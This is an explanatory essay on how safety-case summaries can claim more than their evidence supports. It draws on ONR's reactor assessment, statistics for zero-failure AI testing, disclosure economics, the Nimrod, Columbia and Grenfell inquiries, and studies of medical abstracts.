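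The developers wrote the route map in the fifth row to guide the inspector through the documents. They supplied one for each of the ten examples, but the inspector pointed out that they could not do so for every requirement. In the spent fuel pool example, the civil engineering schedule at first lacked the sources for most of its requirements, and the developers filled them in only for that example. The ten examples therefore probably make the safety case look easier to trace than it was.

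Assumptions had the weakest traceability. The developers' procedure treated them as requirements, but the inspector found none with a code. Tracing an assumption took deep knowledge of the whole safety case. This is a serious gap for anyone writing a summary, because a conclusion can depend on an assumption as much as on a test.

ONR turned the shortfalls into four findings for a future licensee, the company that would build and run the reactor:

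- Finding 0107 is about scope. The licensee has to bring in whatever the process missed, including human factors, inspection requirements and requirements without codes.
- Finding 0108 calls for links that work in both directions, with enough references to follow them.
- Finding 0109 calls for more precise definitions of safety functions.
- Finding 0110 calls for better guidance to authors, and for checks that the documents agree with one another.

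ONR nevertheless judged the process adequate for a generic design and recommended that, on the topics assessed, the design could be accepted. This was reasonable up to a point, because many details did not exist yet and the inspector had wanted only proof that the method could work. But the unfinished design does not explain the missing links between the shielding report and the civil engineering documents. Both sets of documents existed, so the authors could have added the references.

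The summaries of this episode were milder than the detailed accounts. In the Pre-Construction Safety Report, the developers described the new process and said its use had been limited, but they did not identify the gap the process was meant to close or say whether they had closed it. The inspector noticed the omission and accepted it as appropriate for a high-level document, even though ONR's principles at the time suggested the summary as a place to state weaknesses.

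ONR's executive summary says that the tracing process was at an early stage and needed more work, and describes the outstanding matters as "primarily concerned with the provision of site-specific safety case evidence". But four of the six findings in the assessment were about the tracing process, including its one-way links. Someone who read only the executive summary would expect the missing evidence to arrive as the project progressed, but some of the outstanding matters were faults in documents that the developers had already written.

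### The golden thread in building safety

In England, "golden thread" is also a building safety law term for the information that people must keep about higher-risk buildings, mostly tall blocks of flats. The duty comes from section 88 of the Building Safety Act 2022. According to Build UK, a construction industry body, the information covers everything that could affect the safety of the building and its users, from the materials and methods of construction to the maintenance instructions. *Keeping information about a higher-risk building*, the government's guide, sets out what clients, designers, contractors and the people accountable for an occupied building must keep. Since September 2024 it has referred readers to separate guidance for the safety case report, which sets out the argument that those accountable are managing the building's risks. In building safety, the term therefore refers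 mainly to the stored information, whereas in nuclear safety it refers to a path through such information. A landlord could keep a complete record of a tower's cladding and still write a safety case report with a sentence about fire that readers cannot trace to any of that record.

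## How a summary can claim more than its evidence supports

A summary sentence can have a trace link to its evidence and still be an overstatement, a claim that is stronger, broader or more certain than the body supports. The table shows seven ways this can happen, using the lifeboat brake from the defence example. The example sentences are invented, but accident inquiries have found real ones like them.

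| What goes wrong | Before: wording in the body | After: wording in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The author drops a qualifier | "The brake holds a full boat above −10 °C." | "The brake holds a full boat." |
| The author widens the scope | "The brake passed its trials with a 6-tonne boat." | "The brake suits all the ship's boats." |
| The author reports open work as closed | "The maker has designed a heater for the brake and will test it in March." | "A heater protects the brake from ice." |
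| The author leaves out counter-evidence | "The brake held in 58 runs and slipped in two." | "The brake held in 58 runs." |
| "We found nothing" becomes "there is nothing" | "Inspectors found no cracks in the parts they could reach." | "The brake has no cracks." |
| The author combines uncertain claims as if each were certain | "The brake, the cable and the hook will each probably last ten years." | "The lifeboat system will last ten years." |
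| The claim outlives the version tested | "The brake passed its trials with the old lining." | "The brake has passed its trials." |

Some sentences in the last column are literally true. The brake held in 58 runs, and it passed its trials. A rule against false statements would allow both sentences, although both could mislead a captain.

Some of these errors are easier to find by following links than others. A reader who follows the reference to the trial report will probably find the temperature limit and the weight of the boat beside the result. The reader will find the two slips only if the contractor recorded them in the document that the summary cites. The new lining is harder to catch because the link leads to a genuine pass, in a trial report that predates the maker's change to the part. Someone has to trace upwards from the design change to find the outdated sentence. For the ten-year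 claim, every link may lead to good evidence about one component even though no document supports the claim about the whole system.

### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose that testers try 300 times to get dangerous instructions from an AI system, and it refuses every time. "The system does not give dangerous instructions" would be an overstatement. If the system fails in a proportion p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 is

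(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p at 1%, this comes to about 4.9%, so a system that gives dangerous instructions once in every hundred attempts has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing the whole series. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 0.99%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1%.

The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any number of cases above 30. They were concerned that a surgeon may assume an operation is safe after reading a report of no complications, or after having had no disasters with it so far. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, titled *If nothing goes wrong, is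 everything all right?*

A limit of 1% may be far too high for a widely used system, because it would allow 10,000 dangerous answers in a million such attempts. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also depends on how the testers chose the trials. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies independent events with a constant probability. If the 300 attempts were 30 requests, each reworded ten times, and the system treated every rewording alike, there would be only 30 independent trials, and the limit would rise from 1% to about 10%. The trials must also be representative, so a 1% limit based only on requests in English would not apply to requests in Welsh.

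The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 1% would fail at least once in at least 95% of such test series. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that this system's rate is below 1%, but that chance also depends on what was known about the system before the tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that earlier knowledge and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* says that combining several such limits gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level implies. A summary should therefore give the count, "no failures in 300 trials", along with any limit calculated from it, so that readers can redo the calculation.

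### Ten claims at 95%

A safety argument usually depends on several claims all being true. Suppose it depends on ten, each with a 95% probability of being true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So even if each claim is well supported, the person writing the summary can't conclude from that alone that the whole argument is.

If an argument needs ten claims to be true and the claims are not independent, confidence in the argument depends on how the doubts about them overlap. Imagine 100 equally likely situations, with each claim false in five of them. If all ten claims are false in the same five situations, the argument holds in the other 95. If no two claims are false together, one claim or another is false in 50 situations, and the argument holds in only the remaining 50. An author who does not know how the doubts overlap can therefore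 justify only 50% confidence in the argument.

In *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building safety arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) multiply the probabilities of the claims when the claims are independent and together strictly prove the conclusion. When the reasoning falls short of strict proof, they add up the doubts about the claims to get a cautious lower limit on confidence in the conclusion. For claims that are not independent, they recommend a fuller method, such as a Bayesian belief network, which models how the claims depend on one another. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument about cyberattacks, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days of the attack's first appearance. This claim depends on seven components, including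 incident monitoring, the shutdown procedure and the assumption that the steps would follow one another without delay.

Barrett and colleagues gave the components invented probabilities of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17% confidence in the claim, and adding the doubts gave a lower limit of zero. For 95% confidence, each component would have needed about 99.3%, and this was only a fragment of a full safety case. The sum of doubts is exact when the doubts never occur together, not when they are independent, as they mistakenly state. Independent doubts sometimes coincide, so ten independent claims at 95% each give about 60% confidence, not 50%.

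These figures apply only when the argument needs every claim. Two separate lines of evidence for the same claim can make it more probable than either would alone. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) therefore has different rules for combining alternative arguments.

The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, in which 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their totals only for comparisons, such as finding where more work would help most. Printing "60% safe" in a summary would therefore be a mistake, but even rough probabilities are enough to show that moderate doubts about many parts can amount to a serious doubt about the whole.

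### Why silence should count against the author

Economists have studied the related question of how much a seller who is not allowed to lie will reveal. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can say nothing or make a vague but true statement such as "at least six". Buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

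*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) explains that the same reasoning works from the top down. The seller with the best possible product reveals it to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. The seller with the next best product can then no longer be grouped with better ones, so they reveal theirs too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who may withhold any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. If the same held for safety summaries, developers would have to publish their bad test results, because readers would assume something worse if they did not.

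The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The seller cannot lie, and buyers can check statements at no cost.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers understand the seller's motives and draw the right conclusions from silence.
- Buyers know what the seller knows about, even though they do not know the details.

The last assumption is the least realistic for a safety summary. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's model, buyers can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose amount of data nobody could verify, but did not do so. Readers of a system card are usually in the position of that salesman's buyers, because they don't know how many tests the developer ran. If the card reports nine of ten tests, readers who have never heard of the tenth won't know to ask about it.

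### The benefit of the doubt

*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) models investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. It builds on Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). The investors give a silent manager some benefit of the doubt, and managers with bad news take advantage of this by staying silent.

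The manager publishes any result better than the one investors would assume from silence. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on these models, gives this threshold, y, as the solution of

p(μ − y) = (1 − p) ∫ F(x) dx

where p is the probability that the manager has no result, μ is the average result, F(x) is the probability that a result is x or lower, and the integral runs from the lowest possible result up to y.

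Suppose that AI developers can run a safety test with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The equation becomes p(50 − y) = (1 − p)y²/200, where p is the share of developers that have not run the test and y is the score below which a developer stays silent. If half have not run it, y is about 41. A developer with a score of 60 publishes it, but one with a score of 30 stays silent because readers will then assume a score of about 41. If only a tenth have not run the test, the threshold falls to about 24, because readers are surer that a silent developer has a result.

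Readers in this model are perfectly rational, and their guess about silent developers is right on average. But they cannot distinguish a developer that scored 5 from one that never ran the test, which is a serious problem if they have to decide whether a particular system is safe.

Disclosure costs can also stop the unravelling. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) note that the standard models deal with a single piece of information, whereas companies receive many over time. Even with a single piece, Jiang shows that managers publish only news good enough to justify the cost of publishing it. In AI safety, a detailed test report might help attackers or competitors. A developer can therefore have a legitimate reason to redact a result, and readers cannot tell whether the developer is protecting sensitive information or hiding a failure.

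Readers should also discount the good news that an author does publish. Shin (1994), in *News Management and the Value of Firms*, studied informed parties who don't lie but choose which news to release. In his model, managers disclose all the good news and suppress all the bad, which Jiang calls the "sanitization strategy". Suppose a system has a safety grade from 1 to 6, with all six equally likely, and for each grade the developer has an even chance of learning whether the system meets the standard. The developer reports only that it reaches "at least grade 3". A reader who thinks the developer has reported everything will put the probability that it is exactly grade 3 at 25%. Under Shin's model the right figure is about 53%, because if the system were better, the developer would often have had a higher grade to report.

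One model in Milgrom's paper is even closer to a summary. The buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. A buyer who knows how many items there are will assume that each omitted item is no better than the worst one reported. In a summary with room for five of the brake's 60 trials, the contractor would pick the best five. A reader who knew about the other 55 would be cautious, but one who did not might think the brake had a perfect record.

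Companies do seem to time their news in this way. George Mason University's *Nothing to see here* (2025) describes research on how new information reaches share prices. Press releases accounted for an average of 27% of this process in good years but 3% in bad times. Share prices are very different from safety cases, however, and experiments test more directly how readers respond to silence.

The ability to hide bad results can affect decisions before anyone writes a summary. In an example by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a manager chooses between a project that always yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. The safe project is better on average. But if observers expect the safe project and take silence to mean 4, the manager gains by gambling, since he can reveal a 6 and conceal a 0. Observers eventually learn to expect this, and the manager ends up worse off than if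 he had never been able to conceal results.

### Slanting and honest compression

Many overstatements probably come from shortening the text rather than from an author's wish to look good, which all these models assume. Someone reducing a thousand pages to one may drop a condition such as "above −10 °C" because it looks like a detail. A second author then shortens that page and drops another condition. Barrett and colleagues advise that a "safety-case on a page" should stay true to the original argument while emphasising what matters most to its readers, but even a conscientious author can find it hard to do both.

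Most qualifiers in a safety case narrow a claim, so cutting words for a summary tends to make its claims stronger than the original's, even when nobody intends it. Errors that all favour the system are therefore only weak evidence that a summary was written in bad faith.

The qualifiers left in a summary are better evidence of slanting. Suppose again that engineers blamed the brake's two slips on ice on the test rig. An author short of space might cut both the slips and the excuse, but one slanting the summary is more likely to keep the excuse and leave out the slips, writing that "ice on the test rig affected two runs". Word choice alone can also slant a summary. Barrett and colleagues point out that a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong sounds safer than a 10% chance that something does, so they recommend stating the risk.

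Honest omissions and deliberate slanting need different remedies. An honest author who left out the temperature limit will restore it once a colleague follows the link and points out the omission, so clear references, a careful second reader and a little more space may be enough. An author who is slanting the summary also chooses the links, and can link only to tests that succeeded. In that case, somebody else needs to know which tests took place, preferably from a list agreed before the results came in. Readers can then notice a missing result and hold it against the author.

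Writers in the "good news culture" that ONR describes fall somewhere in between. They believe the plant is safe, so they may see the two slips as a distraction and leave them out without feeling dishonest. A colleague who shares that belief may follow every link and still approve the page, so the second reader should be someone with no stake in the conclusion.

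## Accident inquiries where summaries went beyond the evidence

After a disaster, investigators can usually obtain both the summary that people relied on and the records behind it. Three investigations compared the two closely and found that in each case somebody had claimed more than the evidence supported. They concerned an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, and Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats that burned in 2017. Anyone who opened the Nimrod records could have seen that they contradicted what the customer had been led to believe. At Grenfell, one of the test reports was itself misleading, and would have reassured a reader who followed a reference to it.

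### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner and flown by the RAF from 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave led the independent review of the accident, which reported to Parliament in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

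Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which lists three design flaws. The manufacturers fitted a duct for hot engine air in about 1969, ran a branch from it to an extra air-conditioning pack in about 1979, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a closed bay beside a fuel tank and ignited on the ducting.

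Safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, in which it had to identify and assess the hazards and gather evidence that they were under control. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team handled the remaining risks in the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave found that the work became a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

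At handover meetings with the project team and QinetiQ in 2004, BAE Systems staff gave the impression that they had completed the task properly and that the customer could sign it off. But the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work still to do on them, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk category (some hazards were both). For many of these, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of "further work". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air ducting, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave's executive summary concludes that BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of the unfinished work to its customer.

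This was open work reported as closed, like the lifeboat brake heater, which existed only as a design. A reader could have discovered this quickly if the statement "the task is complete" had been linked to the list of hazards. With 40% of the entries open, a reader who looked up five at random would have had about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding at least one open hazard, although probably not H73.

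The project team and QinetiQ both had access to the evidence. The project team had BAE's reports but failed to read them carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. That sign-off was itself an overstatement, because it implied that an independent adviser had checked the work.

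The project team then had to categorise the outstanding risks, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. A link from a summary to the hazard's rating would have reassured readers. To find the error, they would have had to check whether the grounds for the rating justified it.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call". Tracing that incident up to every hazard involving the ducts would have led to H73. The trace might not have revealed the overflow during refuelling, and Haddon-Cave ranks damage from a duct failure as only the third most likely source of the fuel that burned on XV230. But it would have given engineers a reason to look again at a hot duct near fuel. The current manual for air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists air-to-air refuelling among the capabilities that may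 need a separate claim. A similar prompt might have led the Nimrod safety case's authors to ask what the 1989 equipment had changed.

### Why nobody read the reports

Chapter 13 of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, partly explains the project team's inattention. The Ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% over about five years while reorganising repeatedly. George Baber, who led the project team, told the review that his superiors at times failed to supervise him and that he felt "abandoned" when the Ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepts that these pressures partly explain Baber's failures but does not accept them as an excuse. Army Technology reports that Baber told the coroner's court the hazard assessment had contained mistakes. He said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment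 as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

The same chapter describes an honest summary that had little effect. In 1998 a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness warned in its executive summary that low staffing, declining experience and overstretch were affecting the crews' ability to work safely. A meeting on the report dismissed such warnings as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave calls the warnings prescient and heard many of the same concerns at RAF Kinloss ten years later. Stating weaknesses openly does not help if readers have decided not to believe them, but a warning is harder to dismiss as gossip when each sentence cites a staffing return or an incident report.

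The companies responded cautiously. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems acknowledges failings in how it applied its internal procedures, accepts full responsibility for them and apologises. This admission is narrower than the review's finding that BAE deliberately kept from its customer how many hazards remained open. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE adds that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That is partly fair, since most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave could only rank the possible sources of fuel. But uncertainty about the cause has no bearing on whether BAE had finished assessing the hazards. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would try to learn from it.

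### The diagram that points to the hazard log

A year before the review appeared, Kelly described seven traps in writing safety cases in *Are "Safety Cases" Working?* (2008), and Haddon-Cave drew on them in his recommendations. The trap that matters most for summaries is the "approximation to the truth". Many authors draw a safety argument as a diagram, with claims in boxes and lines leading down to the evidence. In Kelly's example, one box claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the picture is more complicated.

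This diagram already has a trace link to the right document. However, an author can draw the link without opening the log, and many readers will take it as a sign that somebody has checked. The word "all" also makes the claim hard to check, because a reader has to go through the whole log to confirm that no hazard is open. If the box instead read "60 of 100 hazards closed, 40 open", the author would have had to consult the log to get the numbers, and the reader would know that the work was unfinished.

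Some of Kelly's other traps help to explain why authors draw such diagrams. "Document-centric" authors aim to produce a document rather than an argument. The "illusion of pictures" is the unearned confidence people get from elaborate, colourful diagrams. Authors write an "apologetic" safety case to excuse a known fault when a redesign would be too expensive or embarrassing. The Nimrod case was document-centric but hardly apologetic, since nobody had assessed H73 well enough to recognise a fault that needed excusing.

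Haddon-Cave's own list of problems includes "self-fulfilling prophecies", meaning safety cases that start from the conclusion that the system is safe, and audits that examine only the process. An auditor who examined only the process could have confirmed that the Nimrod reports existed and carried the right signatures without noticing an open hazard. Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry bring safety cases in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", but the Ministry kept the old name. The new name might have helped a little, because a "Risk Case" with no outstanding risks in its summary would look odd, whereas the name "Safety Case" seems to imply that the system is safe.

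ONR directed its inspectors to the review's chapters on safety cases. In its 2022 guide, ONR also expected a safety case to identify any unresolved issues and give a timescale for resolving them, so "Further work required" would not have been enough.

### Columbia and the slide

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes parallels that Haddon-Cave drew between the Nimrod and the space shuttle Columbia. One was "PowerPoint engineering", the habit of presenting technical work on slides instead of in reports.

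During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera gave a clear view of the impact. According to the findings published by Spaceflight Now, one camera site lost track of the shuttle, another had a badly maintained lens that was out of focus, and a third captured only the upper side of the wing. A team of engineers from NASA and its contractors therefore had to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. For the heat-resistant tiles, they used a model called Crater, which was based on tests with much smaller pieces of debris.

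The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides on which the team presented its analysis. The title announces that a review of test data "indicates conservatism" for tile penetration. At the bottom, the slide gives the estimated volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The piece that hit Columbia was therefore 640 times as large as the ones in the data. (The Board later put the ratio at about 400.)

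The title was accurate in a narrow sense, because Crater had predicted more damage than the small pieces caused. But a model that overestimates the damage from a small piece may underestimate the damage from one hundreds of times larger, and nobody had run the tests needed to find out. The title extended the finding beyond the sizes tested. Edward Tufte, a data presentation specialist whose analysis the Board printed, suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant.

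The claim and the evidence against it were on the same slide, so a trace link would not have helped. The problem was their order and size. The title alone would have reassured a reader, and even those who reached the last line would have had to work out its importance themselves, because the slide described the difference only as "significantly" outside the test data. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that explanations and supporting information drop out as engineers condense an analysis for managers, and managers condense it for their superiors. The Board was surprised to keep receiving slides from NASA officials instead of technical reports.

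In the next summary, which was spoken, a manager told the mission's management team that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through, and that there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris and where it had hit. Within a few sentences, the chair had restated this as no catastrophic damage, with perhaps some tiles to replace, and left out the uncertainty. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

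The emphasis on tiles was another weakness. According to the Board's findings in Spaceflight Now, the foam had critically damaged the carbon panels of the wing's leading edge. Tests indicated that these panels could withstand much harder impacts than their specification required, but the foam still broke through. The Board also judged NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the shuttle's heat protection.

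The Board found that NASA had come to tolerate foam strikes "without sufficient engineering justification" after many safe landings. Columbia's last flight was the shuttle programme's 113th. By the rule of three, 112 flights without a loss from debris are compatible with a loss rate of up to 3/112, or about one flight in 37. This calculation assumes that the flights were alike, with foam of similar size hitting similar places.

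The investigators also found that a claim about the shuttle's bolt catchers, which they did not blame for the accident, went beyond its evidence. Bolt catchers trap the fragments of the explosive bolts when the shuttle's boosters separate. NASA had certified the ones on Columbia by extrapolating from an analysis of similar but not identical bolt catchers, without testing any flight hardware. When the Board had a small sample tested, the bolt catchers fell short of the required safety margin. A trace link from the certification to its source would have shown readers that the analysis was of a different part.

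### The Grenfell certificates

The fire at Grenfell Tower on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people (Specification Online, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report*, 2024). A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding and insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry asked whether the manufacturers had tested these products appropriately and whether the people who specified them could see the results.

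Most of those people relied on certificates, which summarise a product's tests in a few pages. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body, issued certificates for Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE cladding panels and Kingspan's K15 insulation. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, issued them for K15 and for Celotex's RS5000 insulation. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the refurbishment. The products' makers had overstated the evidence in different ways.

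| Product | What buyers were told | What the tests had involved |
|---|---|---|
| Reynobond 55 PE panels | The panels "may be regarded" as having a Class 0 surface, a British fire grade | A more fire-retardant version of the panel, and panels fixed with rivets; panels folded into "cassettes" had failed |
| Celotex RS5000 insulation | Acceptable on buildings above 18 metres | A wall with added fire-resistant boards, which the test report did not mention |
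| Kingspan K15 insulation | Suitable for buildings above 18 metres | One particular wall system, with an earlier form of the product |

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certificate for Reynobond cladding panels covered more than the tests supported and omitted unfavourable results. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* explains that the BBA relied on a Class 0 test of the more fire-retardant product and on a good European rating for riveted panels. Arconic did not reveal that cassette panels, the type used at Grenfell, had failed in testing, although its contract required it to hand over all its test data. Arconic's company president accepted at the Inquiry that this was a "misleading half truth".

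If the certificate had linked to the two favourable tests, readers could have seen that the tests covered a different product and a different fixing. The link would not have led them to the cassette test, which the BBA did not have. The NZ Herald reports that the Inquiry concluded Arconic had continued to sell the panels on the basis of a statement that it "knew to be false". Arconic denies misleading anyone.

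Celotex is the hardest case for traceability. The Independent quotes the Inquiry's finding that in 2014 Celotex tested a wall containing two sets of magnesium oxide boards, in critical positions, to make sure it passed. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit. The test report omitted the boards, and Celotex then marketed RS5000 as acceptable on buildings above 18 metres. An architect who traced that claim back would have found a genuine test report recording a pass. To discover the boards, the architect would have needed the records behind the report, such as drawings or photographs of the test wall. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate* describes evidence at the hearings that Celotex had also misled LABC into issuing a certificate for high-rise use.

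Kingspan kept making its claim about K15 after changing the product from the version tested, and the claim was also too broad. In 2005 a wall containing K15 passed a large-scale fire test. The test assesses a complete wall, so the result is little evidence of how K15 would perform in a wall of another design. Kingspan nevertheless sold K15 for tall buildings in general, and did not withdraw it when walls containing a later form of the product performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008.

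According to the law firm Beale & Co, Kingspan understood that the market would probably rely on its claims, partly because the independent BBA certificate directed buyers to consult Kingspan. A buyer who tried to check the claims might therefore have been referred back to the seller. Until 2015, the NHBC, which inspects and insures new homes, allowed K15 on buildings above 18 metres on the basis of that certificate.

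Heath's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* reports that contractors and building control officers working on the tower said they trusted the products because of their BBA certificates. They assumed that the BBA had examined the tests on their behalf. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report* says the Inquiry found that the BBA's scrutiny was "seriously deficient" and that it had accepted misleading wording proposed by the manufacturers. Filing such a certificate in a building's golden thread would not have corrected the error.

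Competition made matters worse here, although in the economists' models it pushes sellers towards disclosure. Insulation buyers could not check sellers' claims, so Kingspan's overstated claims put pressure on Celotex to match them. Celotex believed it was losing business because it had no product for buildings above 18 metres, and it set out to copy Kingspan.

### Why three disasters cannot give a rate

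Investigators examined these summaries because people had died. Nobody holds an inquiry into the safety case of an aircraft that has had no accident, even if half of its hazards are still open. People who write about summaries narrow the sample further by choosing accidents in which the summary was wrong.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 safety cases, and an accident follows 2% of those with overstated summaries. If 900 summaries are overstated, about 18 accidents will follow them. If only 150 are overstated, about three will. An author looking for three examples would find them either way, and could not tell from them whether overstatement was normal or fairly rare.

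Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. H73 stands out now because that hazard killed 14 people, but in 2004 it was one of many open entries. Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is reasonable, because engineers could have found the danger by looking, but nobody can test it. The same claim about Columbia is weaker, because an accurate slide would only have been the first step towards a difficult rescue.

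Inquiry reports' own summaries have the same weaknesses. The Nimrod review's executive summary says that the safety case "missed the key dangers". Two paragraphs later, it says that H73 was on BAE's list but the company had not assessed it properly. A reader who stopped at the first statement would conclude that no record of the danger existed, but there was one, and the people who signed off the work had not read it. To estimate how often summaries overstate, researchers would need to choose documents without knowing what happened afterwards and compare each summary with the body of the document.

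## Studies comparing summaries with their sources and testing their readers

Each medical research paper opens with an abstract, a summary of a few hundred words, and many doctors read nothing else. Researchers can check these abstracts against the full papers and, unlike accident inquiries, can choose their sample without knowing whether any paper misled anyone.

### Medical abstracts and the papers beneath them

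Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, checked every piece of information in 264 abstracts against the papers themselves. The abstracts came from six leading medical journals, 44 from each, and were chosen at random in all but one journal. An abstract failed if it gave a figure that differed from the one in the body or was missing from the body. Proper rounding was allowed. In total, 104 abstracts (39%) failed, and the failure rate ranged from 18% to 68% across the journals. A second examiner rechecked 42 abstracts and reached the same verdict on 38.

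Many of the errors were trivial. One abstract described 42 consecutive patients, whereas the paper had 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Another gave 15-year survival as 48% when the paper gave 58%, which made the outlook seem worse than it was. The 39% therefore includes all mismatches, only some of which were overstatements. Pitkin and colleagues also did not look for important results that the abstract omitted, so an abstract with correct numbers could pass even if it left out the side effects.

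In *Can the accuracy of abstracts be improved by providing specific instructions*, Pitkin and Branagan (1998) ran a randomised trial to test whether giving authors specific instructions about accuracy while they revised their papers would improve their abstracts. The instructions did not prevent the errors. Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journals could not rely on authors to make abstracts accurate, and that editors would have to check each item in the abstract themselves.

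According to *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, reporting guidance for medical trials, an abstract should contain nothing that is absent from the full paper. The guidance also warns that omitting contrary results, such as side effects, could seriously mislead readers. An editor can check for additions by looking for each of the abstract's figures in the full paper, but checking for omissions takes more judgement because the editor has to decide which results were important.

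Some mismatches arise because the full report changes after the summary is published. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* includes a 2006 comparison by Toma of abstracts from cardiology conferences with the papers that followed. The sample size differed in 24% of cases and the estimated treatment effect in 41%. Many of those abstracts may have been accurate when presented, but a doctor who read only the abstract would have been left with outdated results.

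### Favourable slant

Medical researchers call a favourable slant "spin". Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, define it as reporting that does not faithfully reflect the findings and could affect readers' impressions, whether or not the author intended it. Before a trial starts, researchers normally name a primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. Spin is easiest to recognise when that outcome shows no statistically significant benefit and the abstract focuses on another outcome that happened to improve.

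Boutron and colleagues found in 2010 that 58% of trials with non-significant results had spin, according to Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*. Later counts vary by field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

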